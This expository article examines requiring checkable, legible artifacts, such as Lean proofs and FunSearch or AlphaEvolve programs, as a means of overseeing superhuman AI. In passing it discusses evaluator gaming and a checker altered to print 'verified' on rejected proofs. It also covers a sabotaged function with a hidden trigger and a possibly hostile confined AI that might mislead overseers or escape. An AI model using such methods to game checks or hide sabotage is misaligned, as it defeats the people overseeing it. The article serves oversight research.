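# Requiring legible, checkable artifacts as a way to oversee superhuman AI

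## What it means to require an artifact instead of an answer

An artifact requirement is a proposed rule for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform people at the tasks people give them. Under this rule, people act on a system's output only if it is an *artifact* that they can inspect and that passes an independent check. An artifact is an output that someone can examine without using the system that made it, such as a computer program, a formal proof or an explicit mathematical object.

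The rule addresses the problem of overseeing a system whose answers nobody can produce or judge unaided. Suppose engineers ask such a system whether new encryption software has a flaw, and it answers "no". The engineers cannot redo the analysis. They do not know how often the system errs on questions this hard, because they have no correct answers to compare with. They also cannot rule out that training has taught it to give answers that win approval, or that it pursues aims of its own. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, roughly the supervision of systems that may surpass their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. It adds that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using the field's protocols in production.

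### The parts of a check

Factoring a large number is a convenient example because the artifact is just two numbers. Cook's *New RSA number factored* explains that RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two large primes, one of a series of challenge numbers used to gauge the security of RSA encryption. Eric Lu of Cognition found the two primes on 3 September 2026. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the computation used about 4,900 days of graphics chip (GPU) time, worth some $414,000, but took only around two weeks because many chips ran in parallel. The larger prime has 130 digits, all listed in Gudipati (2026), *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Anyone who doubts Lu can multiply his two primes and compare the product with RSA-260. By the school method, that takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do in a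 fraction of a second and a patient person could do on paper.

The *specification* is the exact statement of what an artifact must satisfy. Here, the artifact must be two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-260. Without the words "both greater than 1", the pair 1 and RSA-260 would pass. Submitting that pair would be *evaluator gaming*, which means getting a high score or a pass without serving the evaluator's purpose. The specification also doesn't require the two numbers to be prime, so a buyer who cares about that has to add the requirement and a separate test for it.

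An *evaluator* is the program that runs or examines a candidate artifact and returns a score or a verdict. For RSA-260 it needs only a few lines of code. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people take it to mean: the specification, the evaluator, the machine that runs it and, for RSA-260, the typed-in copy of the number. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of AI-written checkers and lists what a user must still trust for each one, including the routines that read the input file and print the verdict. In one test, Philipp swapped two exit commands in a checker that had passed formal verification. The altered checker also passed verification, but it printed "verified" on every proof it had rejected. He later brought the exit commands inside the verified part.

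A correct verdict can also be about something other than what was claimed. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, distinguish the claim a person makes, the artifact a tool runs on, and the verdict the tool returns. No tool guarantees that the artifact supports the claim, even when its verdict on the artifact is reliable. If someone announces that RSA encryption is broken and offers the factors of RSA-260 as proof, multiplying them confirms that they are correct, but the announcement is still false because RSA-260 has 862 bits and the keys in common use have 2,048.

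Inspecting an output means checking whether it meets its specification, while inspecting the reasoning means examining how the system produced it, for example by reading the text a language model writes before its final answer. The artifact requirement applies to the output, and a correct output can come with a false account of its origin. Lu's announcement spread widely, and Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether he had really used only "good old pencil and paper". Six days after he found the factors, Lu published a technical description in which he reported using an established algorithm, heavily optimised software and AI coding agents, but the factors multiply to RSA-260 whichever account is true.

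### Finding and checking

The requirement is practical where checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. In factoring, the work of finding grows much faster than the work of checking. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the previous record in the series, RSA-250, took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a powerful processor core. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI model Claude and idle GPUs to factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits, sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored. Checking that result takes only about 8 per cent more digit multiplications than checking Lu's factorization of RSA-260.

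Computer scientists call a large family of such problems NP. Informally, NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and a million?" belongs to NP, because the factor itself is the certificate. *Program search*, which looks for a program that generates a solution instead of looking for the solution directly, also relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve that they built for problems that are "easy to evaluate" though typically "hard to solve". They specify each problem with a function that scores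 each candidate.

Nobody has proved that finding solutions must be harder than checking them across NP; this is the open P versus NP question. For particular problems, the gap in difficulty can narrow. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. Since 1999 researchers had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant $c > 0$ every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow treats the hypothesis as false but points out that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem and is far from a fast method for all of NP. Finding a satisfying assignment faster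 doesn't weaken an overseer's check, because the assignment is as easy to verify as before.

A "yes" can come with an easily checked certificate, but a "no" may have nothing comparable. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could add up its length, 855,597 units. Proving that no shorter route exists took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, though the route itself did not change in that time. The engineers with their encryption software face the same asymmetry. If the system had answered "yes, there is a flaw", it could have supplied an input that triggers the flaw. Philipp remarks that when an automated solver answers only "no attack exists" or "this is the cheapest option", there is nothing to inspect,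 and he found five solvers with defects that could make them give such answers wrongly.

A proof can sometimes serve as a certificate for a "no" answer too. Philipp gives a small example with two variables and four conditions: *x or y*; *x or not y*; *not x or y*; *not x or not y*. No assignment satisfies all four. If *x* is false, the first condition requires *y* to be true, which violates the second. If *x* is true, the third condition requires *y* to be true, which violates the fourth. If the solver writes down which earlier lines it used at each step, the checker doesn't have to search and can be a small program. For large problems the list of steps may be very long, and nobody knows a method that always keeps it short.

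Other questions fall outside this scheme. Eigner and colleagues count statistics, simulation and most work on differential equations as only partly covered by their tools, because strong numerical evidence in these fields usually comes without a certificate. They exclude claims that no tool can express and claims that need testing against data from the world. Only some problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. The case for requiring artifacts depends heavily on how much of what people want from very capable systems falls among these problems, which remains an open question.

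### Lean and its kernel

Multiplying the factors together checks the factorization of only one number. In late October 2026, *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) claimed that a certain procedure finds the smallest prime factor of every number $N$ in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $N$. Worked examples alone could not establish this for every number, so the artifact has to be a proof.

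A proof assistant is a program in which people write mathematics in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Lean, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used for recent results, is also a programming language. A user states a theorem, such as that for every whole number there is a larger prime, and then builds the proof with commands that each carry out a piece of reasoning, such as splitting the problem into cases, applying an earlier result, or passing routine algebra to an automatic procedure. These commands are complicated pieces of software and may contain bugs, so Lean converts what they produce into a single long expression in a much simpler language and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. The kernel applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the expression if any step breaks one. ammkrn,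 in *What is the kernel?*, explains that this separation lets people verify a proof without trusting the code that makes Lean pleasant to use. They don't have to trust Lean's own kernel either. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, notes that with this kind of design, someone who absolutely distrusts a proof can write their own checker. This is a manageable job. Van Doorn (2025), who warned that he was no great authority on the point, guessed that Lean's kernel has about 20,000 lines of code and the independent checkers have 6,000 to 8,000.

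The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks only the proof. To establish what the theorem means, a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses, just as someone has to check that the number on the screen really is RSA-260. This division lets mathematicians accept a proof from an author they have no reason to trust. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean community has verified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in this way.

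Outsiders need a proof's files, not just an announcement, to check it by machine. In November 2026, Google published a new bound on factoring times produced by a system of AI agents. The paper described a Lean version that the company had not yet released, Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported. Until the files are released, outsiders cannot run Lean's kernel on the proof.

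### Checkable and legible

An artifact is *checkable* if a procedure that does not rely on its author can decide whether it is correct against a stated criterion. It is *legible* if a competent person can learn from it, in a reasonable time, how and why it works. The two properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together in everyday work, and some authors define one in terms of the other. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an output legible if people accept it when it is correct and cannot be fooled by similar-looking errors. This is closer to checkability as defined here, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that checkability may not capture everything one wants from legibility.

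| | Legible | Not legible |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkable** | A short sorting program with a proof that it is correct | An enormous machine-checked proof |
| **Not checkable** | A readable essay on policy | A neural network's bare verdict |

The specification for the sorting program must require that the output be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A kernel can confirm that the program meets both requirements for every possible list, and a programmer can see how it does so by reading ten lines. Lean's website shows a similar example, a binary search of about ten lines, with a theorem that if the search finds nothing in a sorted list, the item is absent. A program for this kind of task does not always belong in the top left cell, though. Kirchner and colleagues imagine a superhuman system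 that writes a very fast sorting routine at the expense of legibility, and that routine could have an equally valid proof.

The policy essay, by contrast, is legible but not checkable. A reader can follow each sentence of an argument that a carbon tax would raise employment, and may be convinced by it, but has no procedure for checking whether the conclusion is right. A bare verdict, such as a network's "refuse this loan", is neither legible nor checkable. People can count how often such verdicts were right in the past, which gives them an error rate for similar cases but no grounds for judging the current one.

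An artifact must be both legible and checkable because the two properties protect against different failures. A check catches violations of the specification, while reading can catch problems the specification doesn't cover. For example, a reader could notice that a program that sorts data correctly also sends a copy of it to someone else.

In the mathematics of 2026, proofs have repeatedly been checkable without being legible. Rousseau's factoring theorem has a 13-line Lean statement that a specialist can read quickly, but its proof is about 35,000 lines long. It borrows its method from the refutations of the exponential-time hypothesis, where Anthropic's Lean proof alone runs to some 152,000 lines. Rousseau wrote his note less than a day after those refutations appeared, and said in it that no human-readable explanation existed yet. By 28 October, a paper by Ryan O'Donnell, which Fortnow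 recommended on Computational Complexity, explained the refutation, but Rousseau left the explanation of his own proof to a follow-up paper. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for verified software. Alongside the program and its proof, the AI agent supplies a restatement of the specification in simpler words, and the kernel checks that the original implies the restatement. The simpler version may therefore omit some of what the agent has proved, but it cannot claim more. It makes it easier to see what a program does, though not why the proof works.

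## How program search produces programs that can be run and read

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, returns short Python programs that a mathematician can run, check and read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used it to construct mathematical objects larger than any previously known. They then read the code and found a symmetry that helped them construct even larger ones. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, writes longer programs for a wider range of problems, but many of these programs give a reader much less insight into the result.

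### The FunSearch loop

A user gives FunSearch three pieces of code: an evaluator, a *skeleton* program and a first version of one function. The skeleton calls the function to build each candidate solution. The search rewrites the function but leaves the skeleton fixed. In the mathematical problems, the function is a *priority function*, which gives a number to each item that could go into the solution. The skeleton tries the items from the highest number to the lowest. The user's first version can be as simple as a function that returns 0 for every item.

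The search then runs as follows:

```
put the starting function in each of 10 islands

repeat:
    pick an island at random
    pick two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code
    show both to the language model, better one last
    new = the model's next version of the function
    for each test size n:
        score[n] = evaluate(solve(n, new))    # time limit applies
    if new ran and gave a valid result:
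        store it, with its scores, in the same island

every four hours:
    empty the 5 islands with the lowest best scores
    restart each with the best function of a surviving island
```

The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on computer code, and the team did not train it further on their problems. Each prompt contains two stored functions, labelled version 0 and version 1, followed by the opening line of version 2, and the model writes the rest of version 2. FunSearch takes four samples per prompt. The evaluators run each new function in a sandbox that blocks internet access and enforces a time limit (30 seconds by default). They discard functions that crash, time out or produce invalid output.

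FunSearch chooses which old functions to show the model partly by score. It groups functions that have the same scores on all test sizes, and picks a group with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the group's score. A smaller $T$ favours high scores more strongly. $T$ starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 functions, and then jumps back to 0.1, so the search alternates between trying varied functions and refining the best ones. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

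The islands develop separately, which stops one family of similar, mediocre functions from taking over the whole store. In their supplementary material, Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested how much the parts of the loop matter on a problem with a best possible score of 3,003. The full system reached that score in two of five runs. It never did when they removed the skeleton, stopped feeding good functions back into the prompt, or used only one island. With one old function in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once in five runs, too small a difference to show much. When they replaced the language model with random edits to the code, the runs were still at least 240 points short after more than 50 million programs.

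### Building a cap set

The best-known FunSearch result concerns cap sets. A *cap set* is a set of vectors of length $n$, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector modulo 3. For example, (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3, so a cap set cannot contain all three. Geometrically, three such vectors lie on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each $n$. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to $n = 6$, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities for $n = 8$ at around $3^{1600}$, far too many to try one by one.

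The skeleton builds a cap set greedily. It goes through all $3^n$ vectors from highest to lowest priority, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple with two vectors already chosen. Suppose $n = 2$ and every vector has the same priority, so the skeleton takes them in numerical order. It adds (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because the three sum to zero modulo 3, and adds (1,0) and (1,1). Each of the four remaining vectors would complete a triple, so the result is a cap set of size 4, the largest possible for $n = 2$.

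With equal priorities, this procedure keeps exactly the $2^n$ vectors made of 0s and 1s. For $n = 3$ that is 8, one short of the best possible 9, and for $n = 8$ it is 256. A better priority function orders the vectors so that more of them fit. The skeleton returns a valid cap set however bad the function is. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) calls such a setting "hard-soft", because the language model's code can be imprecise while a strict procedure controls the result.

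For $n = 8$, FunSearch found a priority function that produces a cap set of 512 vectors, up from the previous record of 496. For $n$ from 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes. The record is easy to check. The 512 vectors form 130,816 pairs. For each pair, exactly one other vector would bring the sum to zero, and a computer only has to confirm that this vector is not in the set.

Finding it was much harder. The team's experiments used on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs for $n = 8$ reached 512. When Ellenberg and colleagues later tried the problem with seven other language models, none of their 56 short runs got past 448, even though some of the models may have seen the record program in training. These runs were far smaller than the original ones, so they provide little evidence about how often a full-sized search would succeed.

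Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest cap set grows with $n$. Joining every vector of one cap set end to end with every vector of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of the two dimensions and whose size is the product of the two sizes. A cap set of size $s$ in dimension $n$ therefore shows that the growth factor per dimension is at least $s^{1/n}$. The new record does not improve this lower bound, because $512^{1/8}$ is about 2.181, while the 112-vector cap set already known in dimension 6 gives about 2.196.

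The better bounds come from *admissible sets*, collections of vectors that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Mathematicians had used these to raise the lower bound on the growth factor from 2.2101 in 1994 to 2.2173 in 2004 and 2.2180 in 2022. FunSearch first raised it to 2.2184, with an admissible set of 792 vectors in dimension 12, and eventually to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe this as the largest improvement in 20 years, but the new lower bound is still far from the best upper bound of 2.756.

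### What people learned by reading the programs

The priority function for the 512-vector cap set fits on half a page. A vector with no zeros starts with 8 + 64 = 72 points, and the function multiplies this by 1.5 for each match between the entries at positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5, counting from 0. In the supplementary material, Romera-Paredes and colleagues call these matches reflections. Of the 256 vectors without zeros, the cap set contains exactly the 128 that have at least two reflections.

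The order of the output also helped, because the skeleton adds vectors by priority. The first 128 vectors in the list had no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries, and the last 128 had five. This pattern would have been harder to notice in an unordered list. But the team could not tell from the code alone which vectors were in the set, because the skeleton skips high-priority vectors that would complete a triple. To describe the other 384 vectors, they had to study the set itself and add more conditions. They found an explicit construction from four blocks of 128 vectors, which closely resembles the 112-vector cap set in dimension 6. They suggest studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions.

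Researchers used FunSearch to make its own program for the 792-vector admissible set easier to read. They kept the size of the set as the main score, but subtracted a millionth of a point for every vector outside the set that had a higher priority than some vector inside it. A priority function that scores well describes the set more closely and relies less on the skeleton to filter out bad vectors.

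The new function was longer, but its pattern was easier to see. It used each position number only to find its remainder when divided by 4, and each of its conditions compared entries within one group of three positions with the same remainder, such as 0, 4 and 8. The twelve positions form four such groups, and rotating the entries within any group leaves a vector's priority unchanged. The team then checked that the whole admissible set has this symmetry, since the skeleton could have broken it by skipping vectors.

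They then rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. This made the search space small enough for FunSearch to find a complete set of 3,003 vectors in dimension 15, after about two million programs. In dimension 24 it found an incomplete set of 237,984 vectors, which gave the bound of 2.2202.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a sceptical review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project. FunSearch did not explain the symmetry, and Davis gives 99.99 per cent of the credit to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, who he says noticed it in the code. But Davis also points out that the exchange depended on the code being readable, and that a system with an opaque internal representation could not have supported it.

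Researchers could explain some of the programs found in later experiments, but not others. Ellenberg and colleagues searched for large sets of points on a square grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. The evolved functions almost always favoured points near the edge. Points far apart are less likely to form triangles with two equal sides, but the researchers admit that favouring the edge had not occurred to them before they saw what machine approaches produced. They then joined opposite edges of the grid to remove its boundary. A function evolved on a 9 × 9 grid still did better than random choice on much larger grids, but they could not say what pattern it used.

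### Why the search favours short programs

A short program can describe a very large object. A priority function of a few lines, together with the skeleton, generates the 237,984 vectors in dimension 24. A small change to the program can rearrange all of these vectors at once, whereas a search that edits the list directly has to get them right one at a time.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, add that many of the best mathematical objects have short, elegant descriptions in code, and that many different programs can generate the same object. A search over objects often gets stuck on a messy candidate that no small change improves. Such candidates may have no simple program, so a search over programs is less likely to get stuck on one.

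The admissible sets in dimension 12 offer some evidence for this. Fewer than 1 per cent of the complete sets have the symmetry described above, but all three FunSearch runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. The FunSearch paper attributes this partly to the fact that symmetric sets take less information to specify, and partly to the language model's training on code written by people.

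Romera-Paredes and colleagues relate the preference to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. They say that FunSearch, loosely speaking, looks for solutions where this length is small. Davis calls this a red herring. He estimates that about 40 lines of Matlab could try every set of vectors and report the size of the largest cap set. That program would be not much longer than FunSearch's and would give the exact answer for every $n$. If short code were the aim, FunSearch should have found something like it, but nobody would want that program because its running time is doubly exponential in $n$.

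Davis is right about the formal concept, but the narrower claim that FunSearch favours short, fast programs still holds. FunSearch stops every program after a fixed time, so his brute-force program would get no score for $n = 8$. Davis finds it plausible but unproven that the language model itself tends to write short code. FunSearch's selection rule favours shorter programs whatever the model tends to write. None of the published tests removed that rule, so they do not show how much it contributes.

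A short program is also not always the most readable. In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) say that compact programs are easier for researchers to understand. They are easier to understand than a list of 200,000 vectors, but the team understood the 792-vector set better from the longer of its two programs, which it obtained by changing the score. Anyone who wants a legible artifact may have to ask for legibility separately, and may get a longer program as a result.

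### What the language model contributes

Davis also argues that FunSearch provides no evidence about a language model's mathematical ability. The model is given two functions and has to write a third like them, millions of times, without being told what they are for. He says that even a model that could prove the exact growth factor of cap sets would have no opportunity to use that ability.

He slightly overstates the point. The published code for the cap set problem begins with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and the team mentions removing only the other functions when building the prompt. The prompt may therefore name the problem, but it doesn't include the skeleton or the evaluator. The team believes that the model uses little context and mainly supplies varied, working code with an occasional good idea.

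The 512-vector set passes its check regardless of what the system that wrote the program understood, which is partly encouraging for an artifact requirement. But FunSearch can show only so much about oversight, because the people reading its programs knew far more about the problem than the system did.

FunSearch also suits only some problems. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, it works best with a fast evaluator, a score that shows small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left open. Davis suspects that it doesn't work at all without these. The team says theorem proving is outside its scope because it is unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. Davis also asks how many other problems the team tried without success, which the paper does not report.

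### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the same basic loop but relaxes most of FunSearch's limits. Georgiev and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors or accelerators |
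| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Information in the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, other context and detailed feedback |
| What it optimises | One score | One or several scores |

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models. Its prompt can describe the problem and include advice, so Davis's objection that the model has no information about its task no longer applies.

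Advice can greatly improve a search's results. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small *Nikodym sets* in a plane with $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first, AlphaEvolve found only sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without saying how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it to leading order. They report that AlphaEvolve always did better when an expert on the problem used it.

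The study covers 67 problems and includes the failures, so it partly answers the question Davis asked about FunSearch, but for AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved on it on several and fell short on others. The authors think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, and probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

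### Programs that construct and programs that search

AlphaEvolve can return two kinds of program. In what Georgiev and colleagues call *generalizer mode*, the program has to construct a solution for any size $n$, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. In *search mode*, the program looks for a good solution to one problem within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and the evaluator scores it on the best solution it finds.

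One result from generalizer mode concerns *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible. The authors worked in a space where each coordinate is a whole number modulo a prime $p$. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works whenever $p$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, and uses at most

$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

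points. For $p = 5$ this is 53 of the 125 points. A mathematician can write the whole construction in one line using the squares modulo $p$. It slightly refines the best earlier bound, which had the same first two terms.

Like Rousseau's factoring theorem, this claim covers infinitely many numbers and so needs a proof. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another Google system, which worked out a formula for the set's size and wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language. They compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and in one case used a third system, AlphaProof, to translate the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the argument by hand.

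In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve gave better results when it was given less information. When the authors wanted readable programs that work for many sizes, they showed it the best earlier solutions only for small $n$. They suggest that this encourages more fundamental ideas.

Search mode exists because calls to a language model are slow, while testing a candidate is often very fast. One call can produce a search program that then tries millions of candidates by itself. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. Early programs may search broadly, while later ones make small adjustments to a nearly finished object. The final result often comes from a chain of specialised programs, which the authors say are hard to interpret.

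In this mode, the discovery may again be just a list of numbers. One problem asks for a non-negative function on a short interval that minimizes the highest value of the function's convolution with itself (a kind of running overlap between two copies), divided by the square of its total area. The function $f(x) = 1/\sqrt{2x + 1/2}$ gives a ratio of $\pi/2$, about 1.5708, and mathematicians once conjectured that nothing could do better. Before AlphaEvolve, a numerical search over step functions had lowered the record to 1.50992. The formula fits on one line, whereas a step function is a table of heights. People can check either by calculating the ratio, but the table, which gives the better result, makes it harder to see why it works. AlphaEvolve worked on this problem in search mode and beat the 1.50992 record.

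People can still sometimes learn from such objects. Georgiev and colleagues report that constructions from search mode for another problem, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a separate paper by Terence Tao, a coauthor. Tao learned from the constructions, since the programs that found them were hard to interpret.

Several program-search projects of 2026 also produce search programs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve looked for faster ways to multiply matrices. Users asked the language model for a program that could find the numbers that define a method, rather than for the numbers themselves, and could start from an ordinary optimisation routine. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records for fitting circles into a shape. It also starts with a standard optimiser and improves it step by step, while a separate verifier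 checks the packings. A reader of the final program can learn how it searched, but not why the circles ended up where they did.

*ImprovEvolve* (2026) has the language model write code for basin-hopping, a classical method that repeatedly disturbs a solution and improves it locally. The stated reason is that language models struggle to write effective optimisation code from scratch. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) searches for an explicit matrix that avoids certain patterns and has as many 1s as possible.

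Sometimes the user wants the program itself. FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive one by one. On a test with 100,000 items, the rule used only 0.03 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 per cent for the standard "best fit" rule. Unlike the check on a cap set, which is conclusive, the evaluator can only measure a packing rule's performance on examples, so a rule with a good score could still do badly on items of a different kind.

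Any of these would satisfy a requirement for "a program". If people need to understand a result, they should ask for a program that constructs it, preferably for every size, and should expect not to find one for some problems. They also need to control the part of the code that the search cannot change. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) calls this part "immutable mathematics", because changing it changes what the experiment means. It adds that, without a carefully shaped score, the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes.

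Even a program that constructs solutions for every size can take work to understand. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve program that appeared to produce large hypercubes for every $n$. Mathematicians needed several days to "decompile" it into a construction they understood.

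## The argument for extending this to stronger systems

Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not propose FunSearch as a way to supervise AI. They wrote that its evaluator guards against a language model's confabulations and that programs tend to be easier to interpret than raw solutions. They also wrote that ordinary code is easier to deploy than a neural network, which typically needs special hardware and is notoriously hard to verify against a design specification. These are benefits for someone using a fallible tool. Other authors, some of them writing before FunSearch appeared, have argued that artifacts could let people use systems they have no reason to trust. Put together, their claims give an argument with four premises:

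1. For some valuable tasks, checking a result takes much less work than finding it.
2. A sound check gives the same verdict whatever the artifact's author wants.
3. People can read the artifact, learn from it and notice problems that the check doesn't cover.
4. Enough of what people want from advanced AI can take the form of such artifacts.

The argument's conclusion is that people can safely use a system far more capable than they are if they act only on artifacts that they can read and that pass the check.

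If the fourth premise is false, the other three still support the rule for a narrower set of tasks, such as factoring. If the second is false, the rule gives no protection against a system that tries to mislead its overseers. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the system can affect the world only through the artifacts people accept. This assumption would fail if the system broke out of the computer it runs on, because it could then act without submitting an artifact.

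### Who has argued for it

The idea that work is easier to check than to produce is also popular well outside AI safety. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although people can quickly verify whether it works. He considers this asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, works in a general sense. How easy the website is to check depends on what people are checking for, though, since a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

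Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely most heavily on the premise that a proof can be checked regardless of the motives of the system that produced it. They argue that people can require and validate a safety proof for every action an AI system recommends, even if the system is inscrutable or does not share human aims. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. Proofs are also easy to check. The proof system Metamath has a verifier that is only 300 lines of Python and whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

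Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has four steps: discover an algorithm, write a specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. AI would do most of this work, but people would control the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. Computer hardware would then run only code with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. The plan makes little use of the premise about reading, because Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to find proofs too complex for people to create and don't require anyone to follow those proofs.

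Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, divides the work similarly. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, but the proof takes hundreds of pages. If both are written in Lean, Lean checks the proof and a person has to check only the statement. Miranda warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. After OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, he added that expert review of informal arguments would not scale to superhuman ones.

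Max von Hippel calls a research agenda of this kind *scalable formal oversight*. In his example from *Proofs, Not Prayers*, people confine an AI system and ask it for a calculator app. They then ask it to prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour, and a theorem prover checks the proof. The agenda also includes monitors that enforce formal access rules while an AI system acts. Von Hippel co-founded a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in it, but he is open about its limits.

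The proposal closest to program search came from Tor Økland Barstad, eighteen months before FunSearch. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), he imagines people asking a confined artificial general intelligence (AGI), much smarter than they are and possibly hostile, for specialised programs that are as easy as possible for people to verify. For a problem in physics, they might request a program that generates simulations, which they can inspect and test against existing data. They would also have other AI systems, and people where possible, write the same module independently, and compare the results. Programs that pass could help people verify more complicated ones.

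Barstad's later notes add a reason to prefer short programs. One of his examples is a function that calculates the area of a square. A version that fails for one chosen side length has to contain the correct method and an extra condition:

```
def area(s):
    return s * s

def sabotaged_area(s):
    if s == 7919:
        return 0
    return s * s
```

If AI systems compete to write the shortest function that passes the tests, the sabotaged version loses even if nobody tests 7,919. The argument works only when the correct method is also the shortest, which Barstad claims is true only for some tasks. The argument also weakens as programs grow. In 50,000 lines of code, two extra lines hardly change the length, and their author can give them an innocent purpose.

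### The dispute over checking and finding

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth tries to reduce his disagreements with Paul Christiano, a fellow alignment researcher, to a single one. His best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions to problems are generally easy to verify, while Wentworth does not.

Wentworth's standard counterexample comes from the theory of computation. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. He also thinks people infer too much from P versus NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that finding solutions is harder than checking them within NP isn't evidence about problems outside it.

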